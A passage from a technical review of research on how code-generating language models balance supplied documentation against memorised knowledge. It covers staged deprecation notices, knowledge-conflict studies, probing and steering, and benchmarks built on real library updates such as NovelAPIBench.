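| Prefix on names in text | −8% to −3% | −3% to +2% |
| Synonyms for names in examples | −13% to −3% | −7% to −2% |
| Synonyms for names in text | −14% to −7% | −8% to +1% |
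| False parameter added | −6% to −2% | −11% to +5% |
| Parameters renamed | −14% to −5% | −6% to 0% |

The faults did little damage, apart from the deleted examples and the prefixes in example code. Memory is only part of the reason, because the rest of the page still gave the true function names and the examples showed that a call worked without the false parameter. Python also often lets a program pass arguments by position, so a wrong parameter name matters only if the model writes it out.

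The comparison with pandas shows better how much memory contributes, because the same faults leave the same information in the documentation. Averaged over all nine faults, pass rates fell by 11–16% on the less common libraries and by 5–10% on pandas. As with the prefix alone, familiarity with pandas probably explains the difference, but it helped some models more than others. A prefix in the pandas examples had no effect on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B but lowered the 7B version's pass rate by 20%.

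An accurate example can also mislead. Copying often worked in the main experiments, whose tasks came from the pages' own examples, but for 133 Ivy functions Chen and colleagues supplied the right page with an example that did not match the task:

| Tasks solved | No page | Page with a mismatched example | Same page without the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 56% | 83% | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44% | 79% | 83% |
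| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 41% | 69% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44% | 66% | 78% |

All four models did better with the example removed. One task needed the setting `'SAME'`, but the example used `'VALID'`, and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B copied that setting. The pages were sufficient and free of errors, and the model relied on them, but its code was still wrong. It wrote the correct call after the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting.

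Models may cope less well with a page that is outdated throughout, because no other part of it gives the current answer. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this with questions whose correct answers had changed, counting only those that a model answered correctly without a document. Four open-weight models told to follow an outdated document gave up 17–35% of their correct answers about software and up to 91% of those about medicine.

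### The right functions and a wrong program

A program can fail even when the system retrieves exactly the functions it needs. *Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) tests a system that retrieves functions and code from an existing software project and filters out material it classifies as unreliable. With GPT-4o-mini, the system retrieved exactly the required project functions for all 13 tasks from one benchmark, but only ten of the resulting programs passed. On 13 tasks from another benchmark, it retrieved the exact set for only two, and in most of the other cases it retrieved too many functions.

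Their results also suggest that the same confidence threshold may not suit every model. They combined token probabilities with the amount of disagreement between repeated attempts to get an uncertainty score, then tested whether it predicted failure. The AUROC was 0.905 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but 0.167 for GPT-4o-mini, which is far below chance and means that GPT-4o-mini tended to be more certain when it failed. The test had only ten tasks, so the exact values are unreliable, but a system that retrieved documentation only when GPT-4o-mini seemed unsure would have retrieved it mostly for the wrong tasks.

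Running the code was more reliable. On 32 tasks, the full system with GPT-4o-mini produced a correct final program 78% of the time, compared with 56% for plain retrieval. A simpler system that tested and repaired its programs without filtering by uncertainty also reached 78%. On ten tasks where much of the project's code was missing from the prompt, the simpler system solved all ten, while the full system solved four.

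## Staged conflicts: telling a model that a function is deprecated

One way to find out whether a model relies on a document or on its memory is to make the two disagree. In a *context-memory conflict*, the prompt contradicts what the model would say without it, so the answer is some evidence of which source the model followed. In October 2025, Bae and colleagues applied this idea to code by having small Llama 3 models solve Python problems, telling each model that a function it had used no longer existed, and asking again. The models still used the function most of the time.

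Staging conflicts is a method from research on question answering. Some studies found that models often ignored a document that contradicted their memory, and others found that models nearly always followed it. The reasons for this difference also matter for code.

### Staging a conflict in question answering

Longpre and colleagues described an early version in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions whose answers were names and replaced the name in the gold document with another, so a passage about the capital of the United States might name London.

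Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, wrote new passages instead of editing old ones:

1. Ask the model a question without any documents, and record its answer and the background it gives.
2. Choose a different answer of the same type, and have ChatGPT write a passage that supports it.
3. Use a separate model to check that each text really supports its answer.
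4. Show the model its own background text and ask again. If the answer changes, discard the question, because the model's memory was not firm.
5. Show the model the contradicting passage and let it choose between its original answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain".

They then calculated the *memorisation ratio*:

original answers / (original answers + contradicting answers)

This ratio measures reliance, not correctness. In one example, the model had named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, so the contradicting passage gave the true answer, Otto Preminger. GPT-4's original answers were wrong for 49% of the PopQA questions. A model that follows the passage in such cases improves its answer.

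### Why the results vary so much

According to Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, models ignored the document about 47% of the time in Longpre and colleagues' study but followed it about 96% of the time in Xie and colleagues'. Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that researchers have been comparing three different situations:

- The model sees only a contradicting document, and the quality of the document matters most.
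- The model has already given its own answer, or sees evidence for both sides, and its familiarity with the fact matters most.
- The prompt names the source to use, and this instruction matters most.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 PopQA questions, each with one false sentence, such as a claim that the wrong person directed a film. In another condition, the model's own answer appeared earlier in the conversation, followed by a message that a new source disagreed. A smaller test with 100 of the questions varied the instruction:

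| Followed the false sentence | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it 100% of the time. The prompt's wording can therefore move the result almost anywhere between 6% and 100% for the same model and the same sentence.

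Telling a model which source to use doesn't always work. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, told models to ignore a passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 gave its remembered answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. When told to answer from the passage instead, GPT-5.2 did about 31 points worse with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory. Copying a sentence out of the passage was the only task largely unaffected by these conflicts.

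Two differences probably explain why GPT-5.2 resisted much less than GPT-5.5. Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned that the document might contain errors, whereas Sun and colleagues' did not. Sun and colleagues also took their plausible passages from datasets in which a question has two or more acceptable answers. For a question about the main occupation in an Indian village, for example, one source describes fishing and another lists medicine, engineering and trading. There is less reason to reject a passage like these than one that names the wrong film director.

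Jeripity Venkata did not test the claim about document quality, but Xie and colleagues had already done so by giving the same models both fluent passages and passages in which a name had simply been swapped. The models mostly followed the fluent passages but kept their own answers for most of the swapped ones. A swapped name leaves clues, as when a passage calls London the American capital and then mentions the Washington Monument. But the fluent passages were also more forceful, and one cited an official government website as proof that Néma is the capital of France. Their coherence may be only part of the reason the models followed them.

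Newer models show a similar pattern. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on questions that all five could reliably answer without a document. In multiple-choice tests, the models usually adopted the false answer from a realistic document but resisted documents from an older benchmark that made openly absurd claims. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. When the models had to use documents containing false claims in realistic writing tasks, the share that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about 25% as the claims became more plausible.

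The framework's weakest claim is that familiarity hardly matters when the model sees only one document. Four of the five models followed the false sentence about equally often for obscure and popular subjects. But the models could answer only 40–62% of these questions correctly without a document, so even the "popular" group may have contained many facts they did not know well.

However, Bae and colleagues' own question-answering tests, which also placed one false sentence before the question, suggest that familiarity matters as well as document quality, even with a single document. Llama 3 8B accepted a false capital city in 0.5% of cases and a false Olympic champion in 76.7%, though the sentences were equally simple and coherent. A foreign city is less plausible as a capital than another athlete is as a champion, which may account for some of the gap, but the more obvious reason is the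 model's much greater familiarity with capitals.

The number of documents on each side also matters. In Xie and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 kept its original answer in 8.9% of cases when it saw two passages that contradicted it, but in 65.4% when one passage supported it and one contradicted it. Order mattered too, as Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came last. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) found that the best-performing systems relied mostly on the passages when given up to a hundred of them.

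Conflicts can also distort the grading. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o, as a grader, agreed less with people than people did with each other. In one case, the supplied passage recommended filing down a decayed tooth with sandpaper, so GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched it.

### The same method for code

Bae and colleagues follow the same steps. They write M for the model, q for the query and c′ for the contradicting context, which a template T builds from the model's first answer:

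remembered answer: y = M(q)

contradicting context: c′ = T(q, y)

new answer: y′ = M(c′, q)

A classifier labels the new answer "parametric" if it matches the remembered answer, "conflicting" if it matches the contradicting context, and "other" if it does neither. For code, the query was a problem from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers extracted the functions and operators from the model's first program and used them to write one of three notices:

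| Notice | Claim | "Parametric" if the new program | "Conflicting" if the new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function deprecated | A function the model used no longer exists | Contains the function | Does not contain it |
| Operator deprecated | An operator the model used, such as `+`, no longer exists | Contains the operator | Does not contain it |
| Function replaced | The function is gone, but an identical one exists with `new_` before its name | Contains only the old function | Contains only the new function |

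In the replacement test, programs that contain both functions or neither count as "other". Each notice began with one of three randomly chosen phrases, which presented the change as a fact about Python, as part of the most recent version, or as part of an imagined language that was otherwise like Python.

Because the changes were fictional, the researchers had to simulate them to test some of the new programs. A parametric program only had to pass the ordinary tests in real Python. In the other programs, the researchers made any call to the removed function raise an error and replaced calls to the new function with calls to the old one. A conflicting program had to pass after these edits, and a program labelled "other" had to pass both before and after them.

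Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the model first writes `return max(numbers)`. The notice then announces that `max` no longer exists, and perhaps that `new_max` has replaced it. These are three possible new answers:

| New program | Label | Works in real Python | Works in the Python that the notice describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return max(numbers)` | Parametric | Yes | No |
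| `return sorted(numbers)[-1]`, after a deprecation notice | Conflicting | Yes | Yes |
| `return new_max(numbers)`, after a replacement notice | Conflicting | No | Yes |

Bae and colleagues' rules count all three as correct. A program that ignores the notice is therefore correct if it works in real Python, but one that follows the notice is correct if it would work in the imagined Python.

### Mostly from memory

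The models ignored most of the notices. The table also includes the question-answering tests, in their simplest wording:

| Followed the prompt | Llama 3 1B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 47.7% | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Olympic champions | 100% | 95.2% | 76.7% |
| Function deprecated | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Operator deprecated | 5.3% | 8.1% | 10.6% |
| Function replaced | 1.9% | 9.4% | 25.7% |

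In all three code tests by Bae and colleagues, the larger models followed the prompt more often, as the researchers note when they discuss those results. Yet they conclude that larger models rely more on memory, and list this among their findings on code. The table supports that conclusion only for the questions.

The most likely explanation is that following a deprecation notice takes more skill than following a false statement about a capital. To follow the false statement, a model only has to repeat a name, and a larger model resists more because it knows the right answer better. All three models presumably know common Python functions well, so size adds little resistance to the notice. But a model that avoids `max` has to solve the problem another way, and a larger model is better at that. The published percentages imply that the 1B model avoided the deprecated function in 8 of 156 programs,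 only 2 of which worked. The 8B model avoided it in 48 of 276, and 39 of those worked.

The different totals show that the models did not face identical sets of tasks, which was unavoidable because each notice came from the model's own first program. This makes the comparison of sizes less exact, and the gap between 15.6% and 17.4% is too small to mean much anyway.

Bae and colleagues also suggest that naming a replacement may do more harm than good, because the programs that followed a replacement notice were less often correct than those that followed a plain deprecation notice. But the two tests define following differently. After a deprecation notice, a program only has to avoid the old function, whereas after a replacement notice it must also use the new one. If avoiding the old function is enough in both tests, naming a replacement helped every model:

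| Programs without the old function | Llama 3 1B | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a deprecation notice | 5.1% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| After a replacement notice | 12.8% | 20.5% | 34.1% |

The 8B model had one new problem after a replacement notice. It used both functions in 13.8% of its programs, and none of those programs passed. A program that simply calls both must fail, because real Python has no `new_max` and the imagined Python has no `max`.

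### What a false notice can measure

A model that ignores these notices often writes working code, because Python still has `max`. Of the 8B model's programs after a deprecation notice, 75.7% used the function and passed the tests, and another 14.1% avoided it and passed. The model would therefore score about 90% when tested in real Python. If the notices had been true, only the programs that avoided the function would have passed, and the score would have been about 14%.

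The low rates at which models follow these staged notices also don't show that they would ignore a true one. Someone who knows Python would doubt that its developers had removed `max` or `+`, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that models resist implausible claims more than plausible ones. Studies of real API changes, such as *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), avoid this problem.

A model should clearly follow a deprecation notice when the prompt describes an imaginary language, but whether it should is debatable when the prompt makes a false claim about real Python. Bae and colleagues mixed these wordings and did not report them separately. Wording made a large difference in their question-answering tests, where the 1B model accepted a false capital 47.7% of the time when the sentence simply stated it, but only 4.3% when the sentence presented it as a recent change. An "imaginary language"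 notice might therefore have had much more effect than the averages suggest.

Another weakness is that a program can lack a function by chance. A model might write `max(numbers)` on one attempt and `sorted(numbers)[-1]` on the next, without any notice. If f is the share of cases in which the model drops the function because of the notice, and b is the chance that it would have dropped it anyway, then

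observed avoidance = f + (1 − f) × b

The 1B model avoided deprecated functions in 5.1% of its programs, so its b was probably no higher than that. If b were also 5% for the 8B model, f would be about 13%, not 17.4%. But a larger model may know more ways to solve a problem and vary its programs more. After a replacement notice, 8–11% of the programs used neither function, possibly by chance or as a deliberate workaround.

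The researchers could separate the two by adding a control notice of the same length about a function that the program did not use, and counting how often the original function disappeared. They report no such test. The replacement notice partly avoids this problem, because a model is very unlikely to write `new_max` by chance. The 25.7% of programs in which the 8B model used only the new function are therefore the best evidence in the study that a notice changed the code.

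### Looking for the conflict inside the model

Bae and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict in the models' activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the 8B model has 32. At each layer, they recorded the activations for the first token of the answer and trained a *linear probe* on them. This is a logistic regression, like the one Joren and colleagues used to predict errors, with one weight for each activation. If a classifier this simple succeeds, the activations must contain the information in an easily readable form.

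A probe trained and tested on code reached 100% accuracy in most layers of the 8B model. A probe trained and tested on questions reached 99%. To find out whether the models represent conflicts in a general way, the researchers then trained probes on the questions and tested them on code. For the 8B model, accuracy rose from 56.5% at layer 18 to 63.1% at layer 19 and 80.65% at layer 20, then fell to 72.7% at layer 21 and 50% at layer 22. In almost all other layers, it was close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

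The 80.65% in the paper's abstract is thus the best single-layer result, and the layer was chosen after the test scores were known. It is probably not a fluke, since the layers on either side also did better than chance. But the smaller models had no comparable peak. At layer 23 of the 3B model, accuracy fell to 28.4%, so reversing every verdict would have given 71.6%. The probe had found a real difference between the two groups of code prompts, but it ran in the opposite direction to the difference in the questions. That reversal is hard to reconcile with a single general signal for conflict.

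It is also doubtful that the probes detect which source the model used, as Bae and colleagues say they do. The code data for the probes consisted of 234 "conflict" statements and 234 "true" ones. In the main tests, the 8B model followed only about 145 notices across all three kinds, and the 1B model about 19, too few to fill half of such a set. The labels therefore seem to record whether the prompt contained a false notice, not whether the model followed it. A probe could then score 100% by detecting the notice, even if the model ignored it.

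### Steering the model towards one source

If a probe identifies a direction in the activations, changing the activations along that direction might change the model's behaviour. This is called *activation steering*. Bae and colleagues averaged the activations over prompts with a conflict (u) and over ordinary prompts (v), then kept only the part of the difference that lay along the probe's direction θ, scaled to length one:

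s = ((u − v) · θ) θ

While the model generated its answer, the researchers added the vector s to its activations to push it towards memory, or subtracted s to push it towards the prompt. They did this at the layer where the probe had been most accurate, using 100 conflict prompts for each model and task. An attempt counted as a success if the model switched to following the chosen source.

Steering the 8B model's code with a probe trained on questions succeeded in 25.0% of attempts towards memory and 9.2% of attempts towards the prompt, or 12.6% overall. These rates are consistent with 14 successes in 111 attempts. The abstract presents 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table gives it as the success rate and includes no baseline. The table also shows higher rates for the 3B model, which reached 20.2% on the HumanEval problems and 23.1% on capital cities with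 a probe trained on the same kind of task.

The effect of the steering is hard to interpret without a baseline. Pushing the activations in a random direction might also make a model write a different program, and any program without the deprecated function would count as a success. A fair comparison would use random directions of the same length.

Li, Chen and Tong, in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, intervene in more specific parts of the model, the *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text. A single head can carry both remembered and supplied information, which makes it hard to strengthen one without the other. Their method identifies heads that have a reliable effect and runs the model twice to reduce this interference. It outperformed earlier methods across 11 datasets and six model architectures.

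### Training a model to fall back on memory

Steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Training can instead teach a model when to distrust a document. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The method, Knowledgeable-R1, has three parts:

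1. The model answers the question without passages, and training rewards correct answers.
2. The model answers the question with passages, and training again rewards correct answers.
3. Training takes the answers from step 1 and adjusts how likely the model is to give them when the passages are present, depending on whether they were correct.

The third part is unusual because it supplies the model's remembered answer directly during training. A model that nearly always follows the passages in its prompt seldom produces that answer itself, so ordinary reinforcement learning can rarely reward it.

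The method also reduces the penalty when a remembered answer does worse than average. If A is the answer's *advantage*, meaning how far its reward is above or below the average for the same question with passages, training uses

A if A is positive, and β × A otherwise

where β is between 0.01 and 1 and changes during training. Without this adjustment, the model would soon learn to avoid remembered answers, because the passages are usually more helpful.

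The tests used questions with either correct or deliberately false passages. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of questions of each kind:

| Correct answers | Correct passages | False passages | False passages, when the model could answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 69% | 11% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with passages | 78% | 24% | 56% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77% | 37% | 78% |

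The last column shows the effect most clearly. Before training, false passages caused the model to lose almost three-quarters of the answers it could give without them. After training, it lost about a fifth. Some of the improvement must have another source, because on the questions with false passages, the untrained model answered only 28% correctly even when the passages were removed, well below the trained model's 37%. Answers had to match the reference exactly, so training may also have taught the model the expected form.

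According to the paper's abstract, the training does not reduce accuracy when the passages are correct. This is true relative to the untrained model, but ordinary reinforcement learning was slightly more accurate on two of the three sets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the largest gap was about four points. Giving more weight to the second part of the training closed the gap and kept most of the resistance to false passages.

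The experiments did not include code, where the same habit could be harmful. When current documentation contradicts a model's memory, the documentation is usually right, and a model that had learned to distrust it in such cases might keep calling a function that no longer exists. Because the method rewards correct answers, it could in principle teach a model to follow the documentation, but the training tasks would have to include functions that have really changed, and the tests would have to run on the current version of the library.

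## Real library updates: when the supplied documentation contradicts memory

Bae and colleagues invented their deprecation notices. Real updates make a fairer test because the documentation is true and researchers can run the code on the new version of the library. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) covers 270 updates to eight Python libraries. It tests 11 models whose training data ended in 2023, and the libraries released all the updates after December 2023.

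GPT-5 mini picked the changes out of the libraries' release notes, and two of the researchers checked them by hand. Of the 270 changes, 118 came from SciPy. For each change, a model had to write a short, complete program showing how to use the changed function. The prompt contained either a brief notice of the change or the notice with the official documentation, including the signature, parameters and usage notes.

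### Which updates contradict memory

The updates are of three types:

| Type | Number | Example | What the model probably remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | 45 | SciPy removes `scipy.histogram` from its main namespace and recommends `numpy.histogram` | The old function, and often the replacement too |
| Modification | 128 | A function's parameter gets a new name | The same function in its old form |
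| Addition | 97 | NumPy 2.0.0 introduces `unique_values` | Nothing about the function, but perhaps a similar older one |

Modifications are the clearest conflicts, because the documentation now describes a function differently from the version the model learned. Some modifications may still not contradict that version. If a release only adds an optional parameter, the old call still works, and what the model learned is merely incomplete. The published results do not separate these modifications from those that make the old version wrong.

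When a function is deprecated, memory and documentation disagree about which function to call, but the model may already know how to call the recommended one. Ashik and colleagues note that 27 of the 45 cases involve functions from before December 2023, apparently meaning the replacements. When a function is added, the model doesn't know it but remembers nothing that contradicts the documentation, so these cases mainly test whether a model can learn a function from its documentation.

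### Code that runs but ignores the update

The researchers scored the programs in two steps. GPT-5 mini first judged whether each program used the update at least in part, which gives the *adoption rate*:

programs that use the update at least in part / all programs

They then ran the programs that had passed this step, each in an environment with the exact library version that introduced the change. This gives the *executable rate*:

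programs that run without error / programs that use the update at least in part

The second rate leaves out programs that ignored the update, because many of them would run anyway. When the prompt asked for `numpy.unique_values`, GPT-4o mini wrote `np.unique(array)`, an older function that still exists. The program finds the unique values but does not use the new function. Deprecated functions also tend to keep working for some time, so old code often runs even in the version that announces the deprecation.

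A check that only runs the code can therefore accept code that a model wrote from memory without using the documents, which is the opposite of the problem with RaCGEval's labels.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, measured how much working code depends on deprecated functions. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to adapt 82 programs to different library versions. The model produced 53 working programs, but only 35 avoided deprecated functions. Adding retrieved material such as documentation to the prompt raised these numbers only to 55 and 36. Retrieval helped more when the model wrote programs from scratch, where the number that worked only by using deprecated functions fell from 7 to 3.

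A benchmark can catch outdated calls that still run by testing for them explicitly. In one problem from *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini used the deprecated parameter `bw` to set the smoothing of a seaborn plot. Seaborn did not crash, but the program failed a test that prohibited `bw`.

Avoiding the expected function can also be reasonable. In the same benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini eventually passed the tests on 68.0% of the problems, but it called all the functions in the reference solution on only 46.3%. At least a fifth of the problems therefore had a working solution that left out one or more of those functions. This is acceptable when the user wants a result, but not when the user has asked for a particular function, as in Ashik and colleagues' prompts.

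### What the documentation added

With the notice alone, the average adoption rate was 74.64% and the average executable rate was 42.55%. Adding the documentation raised them to 92.87% and 66.36%. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of the share of all programs that both used the update and ran, about 32% with the notice alone and 62% with the documentation added.

The published counts allow a more exact calculation. The last column adds two instructions telling the model to reason before writing and to check its work afterwards.

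| Programs that used the update and ran | Notice only | Notice and documentation | Documentation, reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecations | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Modifications | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| Additions | 33% | 61% | 73% |
| All 2,970 programs | 34% | 58% | 67% |

The total with documentation is 58%, lower than the 62% average across the three update types. This is mainly because the average weights each type equally, while almost half of the updates are modifications, which had the worst results.

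Documentation helped most with deprecations, partly because the models often ignored the deprecation notice when it was all they had. They used the recommended replacement in 59% of these programs with the notice alone and in 95% with the documentation. With the notice alone, CodeLlama-13B used it in only 7 of 45 programs. The notices probably named the replacement, since the researchers kept only deprecations that had one, so this result is some of the study's best evidence that a model can follow its memory instead of a true notice. Even so, 59% is far above the rates at which models followed Bae and colleagues' invented deprecations, probably because the prompts in this study asked directly for the replacement.

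When an update adds a function, the documentation page supplies information that the model cannot have memorized. With only a notice of the addition, the model usually has to guess the function's parameters.

### Why modifications were harder

Even with documentation, the models used only 87% of the modifications, and 58% of those programs ran. Ashik and colleagues suggest that small changes to a familiar function conflict more strongly with memory than a completely new name does. A model can write the old call from memory and miss the one parameter that changed.

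Documentation lowered the executable rate on modifications for two of the eleven models. GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 77.69% to 70.16%, and CodeLlama-13B's from 41.90% to 14.29%. The other nine models improved.

GPT-4o mini's drop is small, from 94 running programs to 87 out of 128 tasks, and chance could account for much of it. The notice alone may also have been enough. A model that knows a function well only needs to learn what has changed, and a full page gives it more optional parameters to misuse.

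CodeLlama-13B's drop from 44 running programs to 17 with the documentation is harder to dismiss. Reliance on memory is an unlikely explanation, because the model used the update more often when it had the page. The smaller and larger CodeLlama models both improved with the same pages. The 13B model may have handled the longer prompt badly.

### Asking the model to check its own code

The researchers tried two ways to help the model make better use of the documentation. With *chain-of-thought* prompting, they told the model to analyse the notice and the page before writing any code. With *self-reflection*, they then told it to check that the old function was absent, that the new one had all its required parameters, that no argument was invented, and that the code was valid and could run. If any check failed, the model was to write the program again.

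Reasoning first only slightly raised the share of programs that both ran and used the update, from 58% to 60%. Adding self-reflection raised it to 67%. The paper's abstract describes the combined effect as an 11% improvement in the executable rate. This is a relative increase; the rate rose by about 7.5 percentage points, from 66.4% to 73.9%.

More than half of the improvement came from two cases where models had been performing poorly. The four DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, produced 101 more running programs for additions. CodeLlama-13B produced 60 more for modifications, rising from 17 to 77. All other cases combined gained 121 programs. Self-reflection seems to help a model that is performing unusually badly more than one that already performs adequately.

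It is also unclear how much reflection took place. The instruction was to output only the final program, so a model that does not write out its reasoning may never have produced a first draft to check. In that case, the four checks served only as a clearer list of requirements.

A model can find more errors if it sees what happens when the code runs. GPT-4.1-mini's success on Misra and colleagues' tests rose from 44.2% to 68.0% after it received the error messages from its failed attempts on a separate, visible test. The two gains are not directly comparable because the tasks and models differ. Error messages also cannot reveal outdated calls that still work.

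Another remedy changes the model itself. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) uses *machine unlearning* to train a model to stop producing deprecated calls. The training would need to be repeated as libraries change, and it could hurt users who still have an old version installed.

### How the remaining programs failed

The researchers classified every failure that remained with documentation, reasoning and self-reflection. The percentages they give correspond to these counts:

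| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Used the update and ran | 1,994 |
| Used the update but failed because of wrong parameters | 208 |
| Used the update but failed because of a false assumption about its behaviour | 125 |
| Used the update but failed because of missing setup or an unsuitable context | 74 |
| Used the update but failed for an unrelated reason, such as a syntax error | 374 |
| Left out what the update required | 82 |
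| Used only the old function | 32 |
| Mixed old and new usage | 24 |
| Invented something irrelevant, or failed to use the update in another way | 57 |

Of the 195 programs in the last four rows, 173 were for modifications and only 3 for deprecations. The two smallest models, with 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, wrote 79 of the 173. In the most common failure, the program called the right function but left out the changed parameter.

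Outdated patterns persist even when the prompt contains the new specification, as the study concludes, but they are rare in this setting. Old usage, alone or mixed with new, appears in 56 of the 2,970 programs, or about 2%. Including every program that left out the update brings the figure to just under 5%. Memory probably caused some of the wrong parameters too, though the categories cannot show how many. Memory may have mattered much more when the prompt contained only the notice, but the researchers did not classify those failures.

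Nearly half of the crashes in programs that used an update were unrelated to the update, so the executable rate partly measures how well a model programs in general. Some of the crashes that did involve the update came from small mistakes. For instance, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's new `cubature` function correctly except that it misspelled the rule name `genz-malik` as `genz-malek`.

### How reliable the figures are

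The adoption rate depends on GPT-5 mini's judgment of whether each program used the update. Its judgments matched human labels on 91.4% of 1,000 programs. Across the four kinds of prompt, it classed about 89% of all programs as using the update, so if the sample was typical, a judge that always answered "yes" would have matched the human labels nearly as often.

Raw agreement can hide this problem. In *Evaluating Agent Skills for Version-Specific Plugin Migration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second model re-graded 328 decisions about upgrade advice and agreed with the original judge 91.8% of the time, but the weighted kappa was only 0.64. Ashik and colleagues do not report a kappa.

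With documentation, the judge counted about 7% of programs as ignoring the update, which is less than its error rate of 8.6%, so the exact adoption rate is uncertain. The 18-point rise is more reliable, because the judge's mistakes would have to differ greatly between the two kinds of prompt to produce it.

The researchers also did not check what the programs printed, so a program could use the new function, return the wrong result and still count as a success.

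The experiment also never tests the models without a notice, so it can't show how often they would have written the recommended call anyway, especially for the deprecations with familiar replacements. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of how models repair code after API changes, includes such a control by giving each model the affected tasks once without the release notes.

### Results for newer models

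Repeating the experiment with a current model would test something different. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) gives GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff as August 2025, later than all the library versions in Ashik and colleagues' benchmark. Such a model may remember both the old and the new form of a function and then have to choose between them. Documentation can help by confirming which one applies.

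Misra and colleagues tested this situation with models from 2024 and 2025, using library versions that most of the models had probably seen in training. Retrieved documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%, and the best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, reached 59.4%. The right page helps more than these scores show, because the retriever found only about half of the relevant documents.

More recent models can still fail at real updates. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 203 library upgrades from public projects. For each upgrade, the agent had to install the new version and repair the project's code. GPT-5.5 completed 100 of them in its best setup, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 88. The documentation was available online but not in the prompt, and GPT-5.5 in its best setup consulted documentation or release notes in only 18 runs.

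One library upgrade changed the result of adding one to the largest number that a certain type can hold. The new version raises an error, as its upgrade guide explains. Two agents using GPT-5.5 wrote extra code to preserve the old result, and both failed the tests. They may not have been relying on memory, since the project's existing code also depended on the old behaviour.

Luo, He and colleagues then gave the agents written instructions to read the documentation for the right version, find all the affected code and test the changes. GPT-5.5's best result rose from 100 to 115 upgrades, and from 99 to 105 in a second setup. These gains can't be credited to reading the documentation alone, because the instructions also covered the rest of the repair.

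Easier tasks leave little room for documentation to help. Liu, Li and colleagues asked GLM-5.3-Flash to diagnose 16 plugin upgrades. It scored 93.8 out of 100 without version-specific notes and 98.8 with them, and most of the gain came from one task. These scores may be too high, because the researchers graded written advice without running any repairs. One answer received full marks for a security check that would have let a program reach a folder the check was supposed to block.

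Newer agents can also rely too much on a document. Many read an instruction file at the start of each session, and developers often forget to update it. A file might still recommend `print` for progress messages after the team has switched to a logging library. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that two agents working on 40 projects followed the outdated file in most of their choices. Adding one sentence saying that existing code takes precedence over documentation when the two disagree led them to follow the code nine times out of ten.

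## NovelAPIBench: tests built around what a model does not know

Ashik and colleagues' results do not show how much each model already knew about the updates, and renaming a library prevents recall only until models learn the new names. NovelAPIBench, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2026 and revised in September, keeps a task only if the model under test first fails it without documentation. If the model then succeeds with the documentation in its prompt, memory alone is unlikely to explain the success.

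### From a new release to a task

The benchmark builds its tasks in four steps:

1. Install two versions of a library, the last one from before the end of 2023 and a newer one, and list the functions that are new or have different parameters.
2. Collect four kinds of information about each function: its signature, some usage examples, a description of how it works, and its source code.
3. Have GPT-5 mini write programs with a missing part, each with a reference solution that calls the function. Run the solution and build an automatic check from what it does.
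4. Keep a task if the reference solution passes the check, the target model fails three times without the information, and GPT-5 mini succeeds with all of it.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the main model in the study, this left 1,670 tasks covering 856 functions from 20 libraries. Five other models each got their own set.

One task uses `pandas.col`, which is new in pandas 3.0. Given a table of trips, the program must flag the riders whose trips average more than 30 minutes. The description requires "a deferred expression" but does not name the function.

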